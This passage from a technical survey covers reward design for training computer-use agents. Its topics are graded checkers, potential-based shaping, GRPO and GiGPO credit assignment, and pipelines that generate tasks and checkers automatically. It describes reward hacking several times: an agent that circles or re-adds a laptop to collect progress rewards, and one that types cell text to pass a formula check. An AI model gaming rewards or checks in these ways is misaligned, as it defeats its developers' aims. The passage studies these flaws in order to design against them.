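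This is less severe in practice because failures tend to cluster in certain tasks. GPT-5.4's average score on OpenComputer would imply a success rate of roughly 43% if checks failed independently, but it completed 68.3% of the tasks.

Several scoring rules can penalise an essential failure without removing all the signal. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses both gates and caps. Changing a repository's own tests can trigger a gate, which reduces the score to zero, while failing a "blocker" caps the score at a value such as 0.60. If the office address were a blocker with that cap, the $479 laptop would score 0.60 instead of 0.75, but it would still be the best attempt in its group, with an advantage of about +1.52.

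Gates can also apply to only part of a task. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, arranges requirements in a tree. If a critical requirement fails, the branch above it scores zero. Otherwise, the branch receives the average of its non-critical parts. In a task that involves buying a laptop and booking a meeting, a failed purchase could remove all the credit for shopping without affecting the credit for the meeting, provided the developer hasn't marked the purchase as critical to the whole task. (In CAP, a language model helps judge the individual requirements, so this is an example of how to combine results and not of purely programmatic checking.)

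Rana and Ivanov award credit in stages. Their checker looks at whether the agent followed the task's explicit constraints, how close it came to the best possible business result, and whether the records it created are properly linked. A few serious violations set the score to zero. Otherwise, on a scale from 0 to 100:

- If any constraint fails, the score is 25 × the share of constraints met.
- If all constraints pass, the agent keeps those 25 points and can earn up to 60 for the business result and 15 for the records.

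With 50 constraints, the agent earns half a point for each one it meets, and meeting all 50 makes another 75 points available. Frontier models met every constraint in only 25.9% of trials, so most attempts scored below 25 points.

Under GRPO, the effect of this small range would depend on the other scores in the group. If two attempts score 24.5 and two score 24, their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as the difference between success and failure in an evenly split group. If one attempt meets every constraint and scores 90, while the others score 24.5, 24.5 and 24, its advantage is +1.73 and the others' are between −0.57 and −0.59. The reward therefore separates failed attempts clearly only when every attempt breaks a constraint, and is almost binary once one succeeds.

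## Rewarding progress during the episode

GRPO can use a score based on checks to favor the attempts that went better, but a single score at the end still gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions led to a result. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* that this is hardest when feedback is rare and arrives late in a long sequence.

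Successful attempts can differ in efficiency. *ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for training phone agents, gives the example of two attempts that complete the same task, one in four steps and the other in eight. With a success-or-failure reward, GRPO treats all twelve steps alike, although four of the steps in the longer attempt may have been unnecessary.

This problem partly resolves itself over enough attempts, because useful actions appear more often in good attempts than in bad ones. But attempts are slow and expensive. If a checker can run after every action, developers can instead reward the agent as soon as it makes progress, although the obvious way of doing so has a well-known flaw.

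### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it received a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and no penalty when it headed away.

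Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also earns a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, it gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back. It can then go back and forth forever, gaining a point on each round trip. If it loses a further 3 points for each move away from the goal, the round trip loses it 2 points, the same as without the bonus.

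A computer-use agent can find the same kind of loop. Suppose the progress score for the laptop task gives a quarter point for each of four conditions: the agent has chosen a laptop, it costs under $500, the delivery address is the office, and the agent has placed the order. The checker reads the first three from the basket and checkout form before the order is placed, and from the order itself afterwards.

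| Agent's action | Progress | Reward if losses count | Reward for gains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the shop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds a $620 laptop | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Chooses the office address | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Removes the laptop | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Adds it again | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| **Total** | | **0.5** | **0.75** |

Counting losses as well as gains keeps the total equal to the agent's progress. If only gains count, the agent earns 0.25 each time it removes the laptop and adds it again. After three rounds it has collected 1.25, more than the 1 point it would get for going straight to a correct purchase.

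Basing rewards on event records would also stop the agent from earning more reward by repeating the same actions, but the agent would keep the credit for a laptop it had removed from the basket.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide an agent towards a goal is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. They start with a potential, Φ, which is a function that assigns a number to every state. The progress score above is one. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the added reward is:

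F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count less the later they come. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and F is the change in potential, as in the table's third column.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F doesn't change which policies, or rules for choosing actions, are optimal for the agent. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless developers can assume more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the second result and compares rewards like F to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity, where a round trip produces no net gain in energy.

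The reason is easiest to see by adding up the rewards over a whole episode. Each intermediate potential appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Everything cancels except the two ends:

total added reward = γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

where N is the number of steps. This is a telescoping sum. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the agent's choices. The final potential can, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows with an agent that can finish in one of two states. One pays a real reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The other pays nothing but has a potential of 1,000. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent does better in the shaped version by choosing the worthless state.

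The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if the agent has only run out of steps. That state can keep its usual potential in other attempts that pass through it. In the laptop example, the agent would get 0.5 along the way and lose 0.5 when it stopped, for a total of 0.

Klassen's lecture also gives the proof in terms of a single decision. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. If R is the ordinary reward for the action, then:

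Q(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ × best Q in s′]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + F + γ × (best Q in s′ − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation as before, but with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the value of each action. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. If adding a laptop to the basket is worth 0.8 and going back is worth 0.6, a potential of 0.25 lowers these to 0.55 and 0.35, and adding the laptop is still the better choice. The same subtraction applies to the action values of any policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

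The theorem requires the discount factor in F to match the one used in training. If γ is 1, every episode must also eventually end, which a step limit guarantees. Finally, Φ must depend only on the state, so it can be a checker's score for the current files and databases, but not a score for how sensible the last click looked. The agent doesn't need to see the whole state, because the potentials cancel regardless of what was on the screen.

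Shaping is meant to make learning faster without changing what the agent eventually learns. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent would then see immediately whether an action had helped. Developers can't usually calculate that, but they can approximate it. In one of the original experiments, an agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was:

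Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The potential rises with every flag, much as a checker's score rises with every requirement the agent meets.

### Keeping the final potential

Under the theorem, setting the final potential to zero preserves the original objective, but it also makes the added rewards sum to the same total in every attempt at a task. If all eight attempts fail, their scores are therefore still equal, and GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero.

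Hu and colleagues therefore break the rule on purpose when they train TEV, their terminal agent. They compute the potential, which is the prerequisite-based score from the previous section, after every turn. A turn is normally one command and its output. The reward for a whole attempt is:

R = pass + λΦ(final state), with λ = 0.25

"Pass" is 1 if the agent submits its work and a separate strict checker accepts it, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes earns 1.25, one that stops halfway earns 0.125, and one that completes all the work but never submits it earns 0.25. These differences let GRPO compare attempts even when none of them pass.

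No failed attempt can outscore a successful one, but this is still a different objective. Training maximizes average reward, and an agent can raise its average by reaching a higher potential in the attempts it fails. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and reaches a potential of 0.9 when it fails, while another passes 20% of the time but reaches only 0.1 when it fails. Their average rewards are about 0.33 and 0.27, so training would favor the policy that succeeds half as often.

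Hu and colleagues derive a limit on this effect. With λ = 0.25, the less successful policy can earn a higher reward only if the two success rates are less than 20 percentage points apart, and in practice the gap must be even smaller unless the failures are very different. This is somewhat reassuring for an agent that passes most of the time, but 20 points is a large margin for one that passes 5% of the time. They chose 0.25 without tuning it, so there is no evidence on whether another value would work better.

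The size of λ also has no effect when every attempt in a group fails. It cancels out, as the factor of 0.4 did in T1's earlier reward, and the potential alone determines which attempts training reinforces. A faulty potential can therefore seriously harm training on hard tasks even if its weight is small.

### Credit for each turn

So far this only gives each attempt a graded score. To assign credit within an attempt, Hu and colleagues pay each turn for the change it makes:

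reward for turn t = λ[Φ(after turn t) − Φ(before turn t)]

The last turn also receives the 1 point for passing, if there is one. An action's effects may only appear later, however. Reading a file changes nothing in the workspace, but the agent may need its contents to build a correct table ten turns afterwards. Training therefore credits each turn with everything that follows it, known as the return from that turn. With no discounting, the sum telescopes again:

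G(t) = pass + λ[Φ(final state) − Φ(before turn t)]

Each turn gets full credit for the progress made during that turn and all later turns, but none for earlier progress.

To turn these returns into advantages, Hu and colleagues subtract the group's average return for the same turn number, so that turn 4 in one attempt competes with turn 4 in the others. The following example shows why. Two attempts fail after four turns. Attempt A raises the potential to 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, while attempt B reaches 0.25 on its first turn and then stalls. (The figures leave out λ, which would multiply everything by 0.25.)

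| Turn | Return, A | Return, B | A's advantage, same turn | A's advantage, all turns pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.125 | 0 |

A's fourth turn made progress, from 0.5 to 0.75. But returns shrink as an attempt goes on, because there is less progress left to make. If each return is compared with the average of all eight, which is 0.25 here, that fourth turn gets no credit. Comparing it only with B's fourth turn fixes this.

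It doesn't fix everything. Turn 3 in attempt A achieved nothing but still gets the same credit as turn 4, because the progress came after it. That's correct if the agent was reading a file it needed, but not if it made a typo. The same turn number can also mean different things in different attempts. If one agent reaches 0.75 on its first turn and then stalls, while another does nothing for two turns and reaches 0.5 on its third, their returns at turn 2 are 0 and 0.5. The second agent's idle turn therefore looks better, even though the first agent was already ahead.

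A simpler scheme would use the potential as the reward after every turn, without subtracting the previous value. An agent that reached 0.75 and then waited for ten turns would receive 0.75 on each of them. This is another form of the bicycle's problem, because the agent is rewarded for being in a good state and gives up further reward by finishing the episode. When Hu and colleagues tried a version of this, attempts got longer and more of them reached the length limit before the agent submitted anything.

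### Milestones from successful attempts

TEV can compute its potential because each task starts from a hidden correct answer, from which a program can work out what every intermediate stage should look like. Developers who train agents on existing phone apps usually have no such answer. ADMIRE, a method from Zheng and colleagues, instead gets its intermediate steps from the agent's own successful attempts.

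When an attempt succeeds, a language model reads it and writes a short list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". For the laptop task, the milestones might be searching for laptops, opening a product page, adding the laptop to the basket, choosing the office address and placing the order. If the agent later succeeds by a better route, such as using a search bar instead of scrolling, the model revises the list to match.

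During training, ADMIRE compares a text description of each action with only the next milestone on the list, so the agent can't skip ahead. A small language model called Sentence-BERT converts both texts into vectors, and ADMIRE measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. If this similarity exceeds a threshold, ADMIRE counts the milestone as reached, uses the similarity as the agent's raw milestone reward, and moves on to the next milestone.

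ADMIRE matches descriptions of actions, not program state. If the agent taps "Add to basket" and the app fails to respond, the description may still match, whereas a checker that read the basket would detect that it was empty. Such a mistake can give the wrong step credit, but it can't turn a failed attempt into a successful one, because the final success-or-failure score is separate.

ADMIRE then treats successful and failed attempts differently:

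- In a successful attempt, only the steps that hit a milestone receive a bonus. Zheng and colleagues do this because successful attempts often include detours, which would otherwise get as much credit as the decisive steps.
- In a failed attempt, every step receives the share of milestones that the attempt reached, and the steps that hit one receive an extra bonus. If the agent reached three of the five laptop milestones, every step would get 0.6, including the useless ones.

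Each step's total reward is the sum of these amounts, a reward for overall success that every step in a successful attempt shares, and a penalty for badly formatted actions. GRPO compares this total with the average over all steps in the group.

The 0.6 is effectively a graded reward for the attempt, since it is the same at every step. Only the extra bonus depends on timing. Neither is a difference in potential, because if the agent adds the right laptop and then removes it, the milestone still counts and nothing is deducted. The shaping theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply, though the fixed order stops the agent from collecting the same milestone repeatedly.

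ADMIRE instead limits the distortion by multiplying the milestone reward by a coefficient that shrinks by a constant factor with each epoch, or pass through the training tasks. With a factor of 0.8, for instance, about a third of the original weight would remain after five epochs. The milestone reward guides the agent early in training, and later the agent's reward depends mostly on whether it succeeds.

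The method has two drawbacks because it needs a successful attempt to write the milestones. It can't help with a task the agent has never completed, which is where a success-or-failure reward is least useful. The milestones also favour the route taken in that attempt until a better route leads to a revision. An agent that finds a laptop by browsing never reaches "search for laptops", so it stays on the first milestone and gets no credit for anything it does afterwards. If it then forgets the address, its attempt scores no better than one that never left the home page.

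### Comparing actions from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduces GiGPO, which needs neither a potential nor a list of milestones. The attempts in a GRPO group often pass through some of the same states. GiGPO finds these shared states, called anchor states, and for each one compares the actions the agent took there. This requires no additional attempts or language model calls.

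Suppose four attempts at the laptop task reach the same page of search results. The reward is 1 for success, and each step of delay reduces it by 5%:

| Action on the results page | What happens later | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the $479 laptop | Succeeds after 5 more steps | 0.77 | +1.19 |
| Goes to the next page | Succeeds after 9 more steps | 0.63 | +0.79 |
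| Opens the $620 laptop | Fails | 0 | −0.99 |
| Opens a tablet | Fails | 0 | −0.99 |

Ordinary GRPO would give the two successes equal credit. This method gives the direct choice more credit than the detour because it discounts later successes. In the original paper's example from WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the method ranks opening the first item above opening the second, and both above going to the next page.

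The step advantage doesn't replace the ordinary one. As *State2State* (2026) sets out, GiGPO adds the two together:

advantage of an action = advantage of the whole attempt + ω × advantage within the anchor state

where ω controls how much the comparison between steps counts. An action taken in a state that no other attempt reached has nothing to compete with, so only the advantage of the whole attempt remains.

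This avoids the weakness of comparing turns by number, since every action in a step group starts from the same position. But it only redistributes existing credit. If all four attempts had failed, all the returns and step advantages would be 0. GiGPO with a success-or-failure reward therefore doesn't help groups without any success, whereas TEV's potential does. The two ideas are compatible, and a developer could replace the success-or-failure reward with a graded score from a checker.

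For computer-use agents, the difficult part is deciding when two states are the same. *TAPO* (2026) describes GiGPO as grouping steps with the same observation, which for these agents would usually mean the same screenshot. Identical screens can hide different states, as the paired examples from Android apps showed. For example, two agents may see the same checkout button after one selected the office address on an earlier page and the other selected the home address. Pressing the button is right for only one of them, but GiGPO would treat it as the same action in the same state. Screenshots of the same state can also differ, for example because of a clock in the corner of the screen.

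If a checker can read the program's data, developers could group steps by that data instead and leave out irrelevant fields such as timestamps. This should make the groups more accurate, though probably smaller. The program's data still wouldn't capture everything, because two agents in the same program state may remember different things about how they got there.

Tang and colleagues train a phone agent with GiGPO and add another kind of step reward. A vision-language model looks at the screenshots before and after each action, along with the earlier actions, and judges whether the latest one helped. The agent therefore gets step-by-step information from two sources, neither of which is a program that reads state after every action.

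### Leaving the timing to a critic

Developers can also give a graded reward only once and rely on training to determine when in the attempt it was earned. In T1, Yang and colleagues run the checker after the attempt and attach the whole score, 0.05 points per passed check, to the last piece of text the agent produced. They add no shaping and no rewards for individual turns, so T1's reward is graded but not per-step in the terms used here.

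The timing comes from PPO's critic, which predicts the final score at each point in an attempt from what has happened so far. T1 uses no discounting, so the advantage of an action comes down to a simple difference:

advantage = final score − score predicted before the action

Suppose the critic predicts a final score of 0.3 until the agent finds the cause of a bug, and 0.5 afterwards. If the attempt ends with a score of 0.5, every action up to and including the discovery has an advantage of +0.2, and every later action has an advantage of 0. As in TEV, the actions leading up to the progress also get credit, but those after it do not.

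PPO computes this advantage by adding up the changes in the critic's prediction from one step to the next, and the intermediate predictions cancel just as the potentials do. The critic is in effect a learned potential, and it comes close to Klassen's ideal if its predictions are good. Its prediction can also rise when the agent makes progress that no check covers. For example, finding the cause of a bug doesn't change any file, so a potential based on files would stay flat until the agent wrote the fix.

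A critic that predicts badly, however, adds noise to the advantages instead of removing it. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in results their critics could explain, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a score below 0 means the critic adds noise. In an earlier run with a success-or-failure reward, an untrained critic started at −33.6 and was still below 0 in 30 of the 58 steps they recorded. Before the run with the graded reward, they trained the critic for one epoch on another set of tasks, and its score then settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs used different tasks and rewards, so this training may not account for the whole improvement.

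A critic also needs a lot of computing resources. T1's critic is a second full-size copy of a 122-billion-parameter model, and it has to take turns with the agent on the same hardware. TEV and GiGPO compare attempts with each other instead of using a critic, but they need several attempts at each task, while T1 needs only one per training step.

A critic can't make up for a reward that barely varies, either. If nearly every attempt scores 0, the critic learns to predict 0 everywhere and, as Hu and colleagues point out, the advantages nearly vanish. T1 therefore still needs a checker that scores failed attempts differently.

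## Writing tasks and checkers automatically

All of these reward rules need a checker for every task, and people write checkers slowly. OSWorld and AndroidWorld have fewer than 500 tasks between them, while the CUA-Gym training runs used 10,858. Wang and colleagues say an expert needs hours to create one training task by hand. At three hours each, one person would need about 50 years of full-time work to write the 32,112 tasks in CUA-Gym.

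According to Wei and colleagues, besides writing the checks, a developer has to think of a plausible goal and prepare the files, folders, browser history or emails that the task requires. These have to be consistent with one another, and little of the work can be reused for the next application.

Language models can now write most of this code. It's harder to make sure that the instruction, the starting state and the checker all describe the same task.

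### Artifact drift

Suppose a developer asks a model to write the instruction, the shop's data and the checker for the laptop task in three separate requests. The instruction is "buy a laptop under $500 and ship it to the office". The shop has realistic laptops, but the cheapest costs $520. The checker requires an address labelled "Office", but the customer's account labels it "Work". Each part looks reasonable on its own, but no agent can pass the task because the parts don't match.

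Rana and Ivanov, who developed Anchor, call this artifact drift. With a success-or-failure reward, such a task wastes every group of attempts. A graded reward may do more harm, because training will favor any behavior that passes the remaining checks, such as buying the $520 laptop.

Even a careful pipeline can miss drift. In one task printed in the CUA-Gym paper, the agent reads poll results in an imitation of Slack, makes a five-slide presentation and exports it as a PDF. The checker returns 0 unless it finds the presentation on the desktop, named "feature_priority_q2.pptx". The instruction doesn't give that name, so unless one of the Slack messages does, an agent could make a perfect presentation and still score 0.

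The four pipelines below try to prevent drift by deriving the parts of a task from a common source. They differ in which part they create first:

| Pipeline | Created first | Source of the right answer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym | The instruction and a list of what the starting state must contain | A solved copy of the environment, built by a model | 32,112 tasks in 110 environments |
| OpenComputer | Code that reads each application's state | Checks that a model writes for each task using that code | 1,000 tasks in 33 applications |
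| InfiniteWeb | Tasks for a website that doesn't exist yet | Data and tests that a model derives from the tasks | Up to 600 tasks in its training experiments |
| TEV-Gym | A complete and correct set of hidden data | The hidden data | 1,170 environments in seven domains |

Hu and colleagues built the TEV-Gym dataset to train their terminal agent, so its tasks involve files and commands. The other three are for agents that use a screen.

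### CUA-Gym: two agents that have to agree

CUA-Gym starts with a tree of each application's features, which a model compiles from documentation and web research. The tree for LibreOffice Calc has 147 individual features, such as conditional formatting. A sampler picks features, difficulty levels and kinds of work, favoring combinations that have few tasks so far. For each combination, a model writes an instruction and a context, which lists the files and data that the starting state must contain. The pipeline sends an instruction back for rewriting if it is too similar to an earlier one.

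Coding agents then build the task. One of them, the Generator, writes two scripts and runs them on separate virtual machines. The first script creates the starting state and the second a solved state. One spreadsheet task is to pad employee numbers to five digits. The first script creates a sheet with five numbers and an empty column beside them, and the second creates the same sheet but fills the column with formulas such as =TEXT(A2,"00000").

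A different agent, the Discriminator, writes the reward function. Wang and colleagues separate the two jobs because an agent that has built the solution tends to check for its own steps instead of the required result. In the laptop task, for instance, its checker might accept only the laptop the agent had bought, even if several others also met the requirements.

The Discriminator therefore runs as a separate process and can't open the Generator's scripts or working folder. It can read the instruction, the context, a file of technical notes on the application, and the state of both virtual machines. (The paper's abstract says that it writes the reward "from the task specification alone", but according to the method section and the table of access rights, it can also inspect both machines.) The Generator, in turn, can't read the reward function and receives only a written review.

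A third agent, the Orchestrator, accepts the task if it meets five conditions:

- The script for the starting state runs without an error.
- The script for the solved state runs without an error.
- The solved state scores exactly 1.
- The starting state scores exactly 0.
- The reward function contains none of six forbidden patterns.

The forbidden patterns include marking a check as passed without computing anything and giving credit just because a file exists. If the task fails any condition, the agents revise their work, for up to five rounds. Wang and colleagues found that the tasks still failing after five rounds mostly had ambiguous instructions or impossible requirements, which no change to the scripts would fix.

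These conditions test the reward function only at the starting and solved states, but a graded reward also has to be right for the states in between. For example, the checker for the employee numbers awards 0.3 for formulas that refer to the correct cells, but the printed code only tests whether each cell contains text such as "A2". An agent could get the full 0.3 by typing the text "A2" to "A6" into the five cells instead of formulas. The checker would still meet the conditions, because the starting state would score 0 and the solved state 1.

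The barrier doesn't make the two agents fully independent either. If the Generator misunderstands the instruction, the Discriminator can see the resulting "solved" state and may write a checker that accepts the same mistake. Both agents also read the same technical notes, so an error in the notes could mislead them in the same way.

Tasks that pass go through two more filters. In the first, models from several different families vote to keep the task, reject it or revise its instruction. The task is kept if a strict majority votes to keep or revise it. If most vote to revise, the pipeline adopts one of the suggested instructions. The new instruction can clear up an ambiguity, but the Discriminator has already written the checker for the old one, so the change could introduce new drift between the two. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks.

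In the second filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times. The reward function scores the results, and so does a vision-language model that sees the final screenshot and a list of criteria. If their average scores differ too much, the pipeline returns the task to the Discriminator and drops it if two revisions don't resolve the disagreement. The pipeline also drops tasks on which both averages are 0 and keeps only some of the tasks that Claude solves immediately.

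Trial runs removed another 1,278 tasks. Together, the two filters rejected about 12% of the tasks that had met all five conditions. Some of the rejected tasks may have been sound, because a task that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solves could be impossible or just too hard for that model. Rejecting both kinds limits how difficult the dataset can be.

The final dataset covers 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications, and averages about 290 tasks per environment. Wang and colleagues label 45% of the tasks as hard, and 38% involve more than one application. Agents also built the web applications. One agent researched the real product and wrote a specification, and another wrote the code. A third tried every button and form in an automated browser and reported faults for the second to fix. The median application has about 5,700 lines of code.

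### OpenComputer: checkers before tasks

OpenComputer reverses the usual order by having a coding agent first write the module that reads an application's state and test it on the running application. The tests cover correct and incorrect results, missing files, and cases where the application isn't open. A repair loop then uses real attempts to find mistakes the tests missed.

Only then does a model propose tasks, and it does so without seeing which commands the module offers. Wei and colleagues withhold the list because a model that had it might propose only tasks that are easy to check. The pipeline discards proposals that are too short or trivial, or whose starting files would be hard to create convincingly. It then compares the rest with the module:

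- If an existing command can check the result, the task stays.
- If a program could read the result but no command does so yet, the coding agent adds one.
- If no program can read the result, the task doesn't qualify.

For example, a request to set a slide's title to 32 points would qualify, but a request to make the slide look more professional wouldn't. For each remaining task, the pipeline creates the starting files and saves them with the instruction and the checks.

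This order ensures that a program can read whatever the checks test, but the checks can still test the wrong things. In the laptop task, a model might write checks for the product, the price and the completed order but omit the address. Every command would work correctly, but the checker would still pass an order sent to the customer's home. A finished OpenComputer task also has no solved copy, so it lacks an equivalent of CUA-Gym's test that a correct result scores 1.

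The darktable checker looked for tags in the wrong database. Because many tasks share one module, this mistake could have affected every task that involved tags, but correcting a shared command also fixes all of those tasks at once.

### InfiniteWeb: a website built around its tasks

InfiniteWeb starts with a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a picture of a real website whose style it should imitate. Both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A language model writes tasks people might want to do on such a site, and the pipeline derives everything else from them.

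First, it works out which records and pages the site needs and which functions the pages should share. A site for shopping tasks, for example, needs records of products, baskets and orders. All its pages use the same function to add a product to the basket, because pages that a model writes separately often use incompatible data formats.

The model then creates data that makes the tasks possible. If a task asks for a product under $50, the catalogue must contain one. This step would have prevented the mismatch between the $500 limit and the $520 laptop.

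Next, the model writes the site's code and a set of tests, both based on the same data. If the catalogue contains two products under $50, priced at $29.99 and $45.00, a test checks that a search for products under $50 returns exactly those two. When a test fails, the model receives the expected result, the actual result and the relevant code, and tries to fix the problem. This repeats until every test passes or the pipeline reaches its repair limit. Another part of the pipeline designs the pages at the same time.

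Zhang and colleagues test only the functions that the tasks require, which makes testing much more manageable. They argue that an agent in training visits only a small part of the site, so faults elsewhere don't affect what it learns. But an untrained agent makes mistakes and may need functions that a direct solution doesn't use. If the button for removing an item from the basket is broken, for example, an agent that has added the wrong laptop can't correct its mistake.

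The pipeline writes the task's checker last. The earlier tests cover the website's functions, so a site can pass all of them and still have a faulty checker. CUA-Gym's conditions would have caught the newsletter checker described earlier, which gives credit to an agent that does nothing.

Several related projects also generate web environments with programmatic checkers. Wei and colleagues report that GUI-Genesis rebuilds mobile apps as lightweight web applications. Wang and colleagues count 969 tasks in GUI-Genesis and 1,260 tasks across 10 web environments in WebArena-Infinity. They say AutoWebWorld represents a website as a finite-state machine, a list of possible states and the actions that lead from one to another.

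### TEV-Gym: starting from the answer

In the other three pipelines, a model decides what a correct result looks like for each task. Hu and colleagues instead have a program create the correct result first and then work backwards to a problem. They call the result a latent world, a complete set of correct data that the agent never sees.

They demonstrate the method with an accounting task, which is outside the dataset's seven domains but comes from the same pipeline. The agent has to reconstruct a fictitious company's accounts from several conflicting documents. The pipeline creates the task as follows:

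1. A program generates two years of accounts that balance. The company has $246 million in cash at the end of 2025. The program also decides which errors it will add later.
2. It lays out the stages of the work and records which ones depend on others. These stages provide the basis for the progress score described earlier.
3. It writes the accounts into annual reports and a structured data file. It then reconstructs the original accounts from these documents to confirm that no information has been lost.
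4. It adds the errors. The first annual report now gives the cash figure as $239 million, and an amended version gives $243 million. The data file contains both the false $239 million and a later, correct entry of $246 million.
5. It writes the instruction and a policy on which source to trust. When the latest entry in the data file disagrees with a report, the data file takes priority.
6. It prepares hidden tests of the grading. Changes that don't affect a correct answer's meaning must leave its score the same, and plausible but outdated answers must fail.

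The program starts with the answer, $246 million, which the agent can work out by applying the policy. The instruction, documents, checker and progress score all come from the same accounts, so they are much less likely to be inconsistent with one another.

Coding agents wrote the programs that generate these tasks, and Hu and colleagues reviewed the specifications. The programs then run without a language model. Running one with a new seed, the number that determines its random choices, produces different data, errors and answers. Generating a new environment takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time.

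Each environment must pass eight automatic tests, or gates. One gate runs two solvers that share no code with each other or with the checker. The solvers must produce identical files, and the first solver's files must score exactly 1. If the solvers disagree, Hu and colleagues assume that the specification is unclear and reject the environment.

Another gate tests partial credit, which CUA-Gym's five conditions don't cover. Partly correct work must score between 0 and 1. The score must rise to 1 without falling as a program works through the reference solution, and it must fall if correct work is destroyed. Other gates test whether cheating can earn credit.

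Because a program has already solved every task, TEV-Gym can keep tasks that current models can't solve. Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash attempt 92 of the environments eight times each, and it never solved 26 of them. A filter based on that model's trial runs would probably have removed many of these, even though they are among the tasks where partial credit is most useful.

Starting from the answer still allows some mistakes. If the instruction is ambiguous, both solvers may interpret it the same way, while an agent reasonably interprets it differently. The method also works only where a program can generate a complete and correct answer, so Hu and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on live services and open-ended requests to improve something. Each new kind of work requires a new generating program.

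The same approach could probably work for imitation web applications, because their starting states are already data. For the laptop task, a program could create the finished order first, then remove it and add unsuitable products to the catalogue. Real desktop software would be harder, since the program would have to produce correct intermediate states in each application's format.

### Checkers written from the agent's view

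Hu and colleagues also tested checkers written without access to the hidden answer. They kept the rest of the pipeline but had GPT-5.6 Sol write each checker using only the material available to the agent. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a success-or-failure reward, using groups of 24 attempts.

Training discarded 88% of the groups because all 24 attempts in each group had received the same reward. Each training step needed eight usable groups, so at that rate it had to sample about 67 groups, or 1,600 attempts. A step took 22.3 GPU-hours, compared with 16.7 when the reward was also success or failure but the checkers used the hidden answer.

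One likely reason is that a model without the answer has to solve the task before it can write a good checker. In the accounting example, it would have to work out that the correct figure is $246 million. If it settled on $243 million, its checker would reject every correct attempt. The model that inspected finished work in StateAct had the same difficulty.

Training can discard 88% of groups even with accurate checkers if the tasks are hard enough, so the figure doesn't measure how many checkers were wrong. With groups of 24, an agent that succeeds in 0.5% of its attempts will have no successes in about 88% of groups. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the attempts in the discarded groups all passed or all failed, or how many groups training discarded when the checkers used the hidden answer. The extra computing time suggests that the checkers written without the answer made the problem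 worse, although longer attempts would also have increased computing time.

The trained models' scores don't settle the question either. The model trained with these checkers averaged 0.24 on the computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, and the one trained with hidden-answer checkers averaged 0.25, the same as before training. In another version, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the instruction first and then the input files, checker and solution, with no hidden data. The model trained on those tasks averaged 0.23. With only a success-or-failure reward, even checkers based on the correct answer didn't raise the average score.

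## How often checkers are wrong, and how they are tested

Automatic pipelines produce far more checkers than people can read line by line, and some of them will be wrong. A checker can give a false pass, accepting work that doesn't meet the task's requirements, or a false fail, rejecting work that does.

In the laptop task, a checker that doesn't check the delivery address gives full marks to an order sent to the customer's home instead of the office, which is a false pass. A checker that requires the exact text "12 Main Street" produces a false fail when it rejects an order addressed to "12 Main St.", which would still reach the office. With a graded reward, such a mistake may affect only one check, so the score is too high or too low by that check's weight.

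### How each error distorts training

Both errors affect training even if the agent never looks for weaknesses in the checker. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the laptop task with a success-or-failure reward. Four attempts buy a suitable laptop, but only one of them ships it to the office. With a correct checker, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.475 and the other seven get −0.354. With a checker that ignores the address, all four purchases get +0.94, so training reinforces home delivery as strongly as office delivery. Changing the address takes extra clicks that can go wrong, so the agent may learn to skip it. Once all eight attempts buy a suitable laptop, every advantage is zero and the agent stops improving, even if most orders still go to the wrong place.

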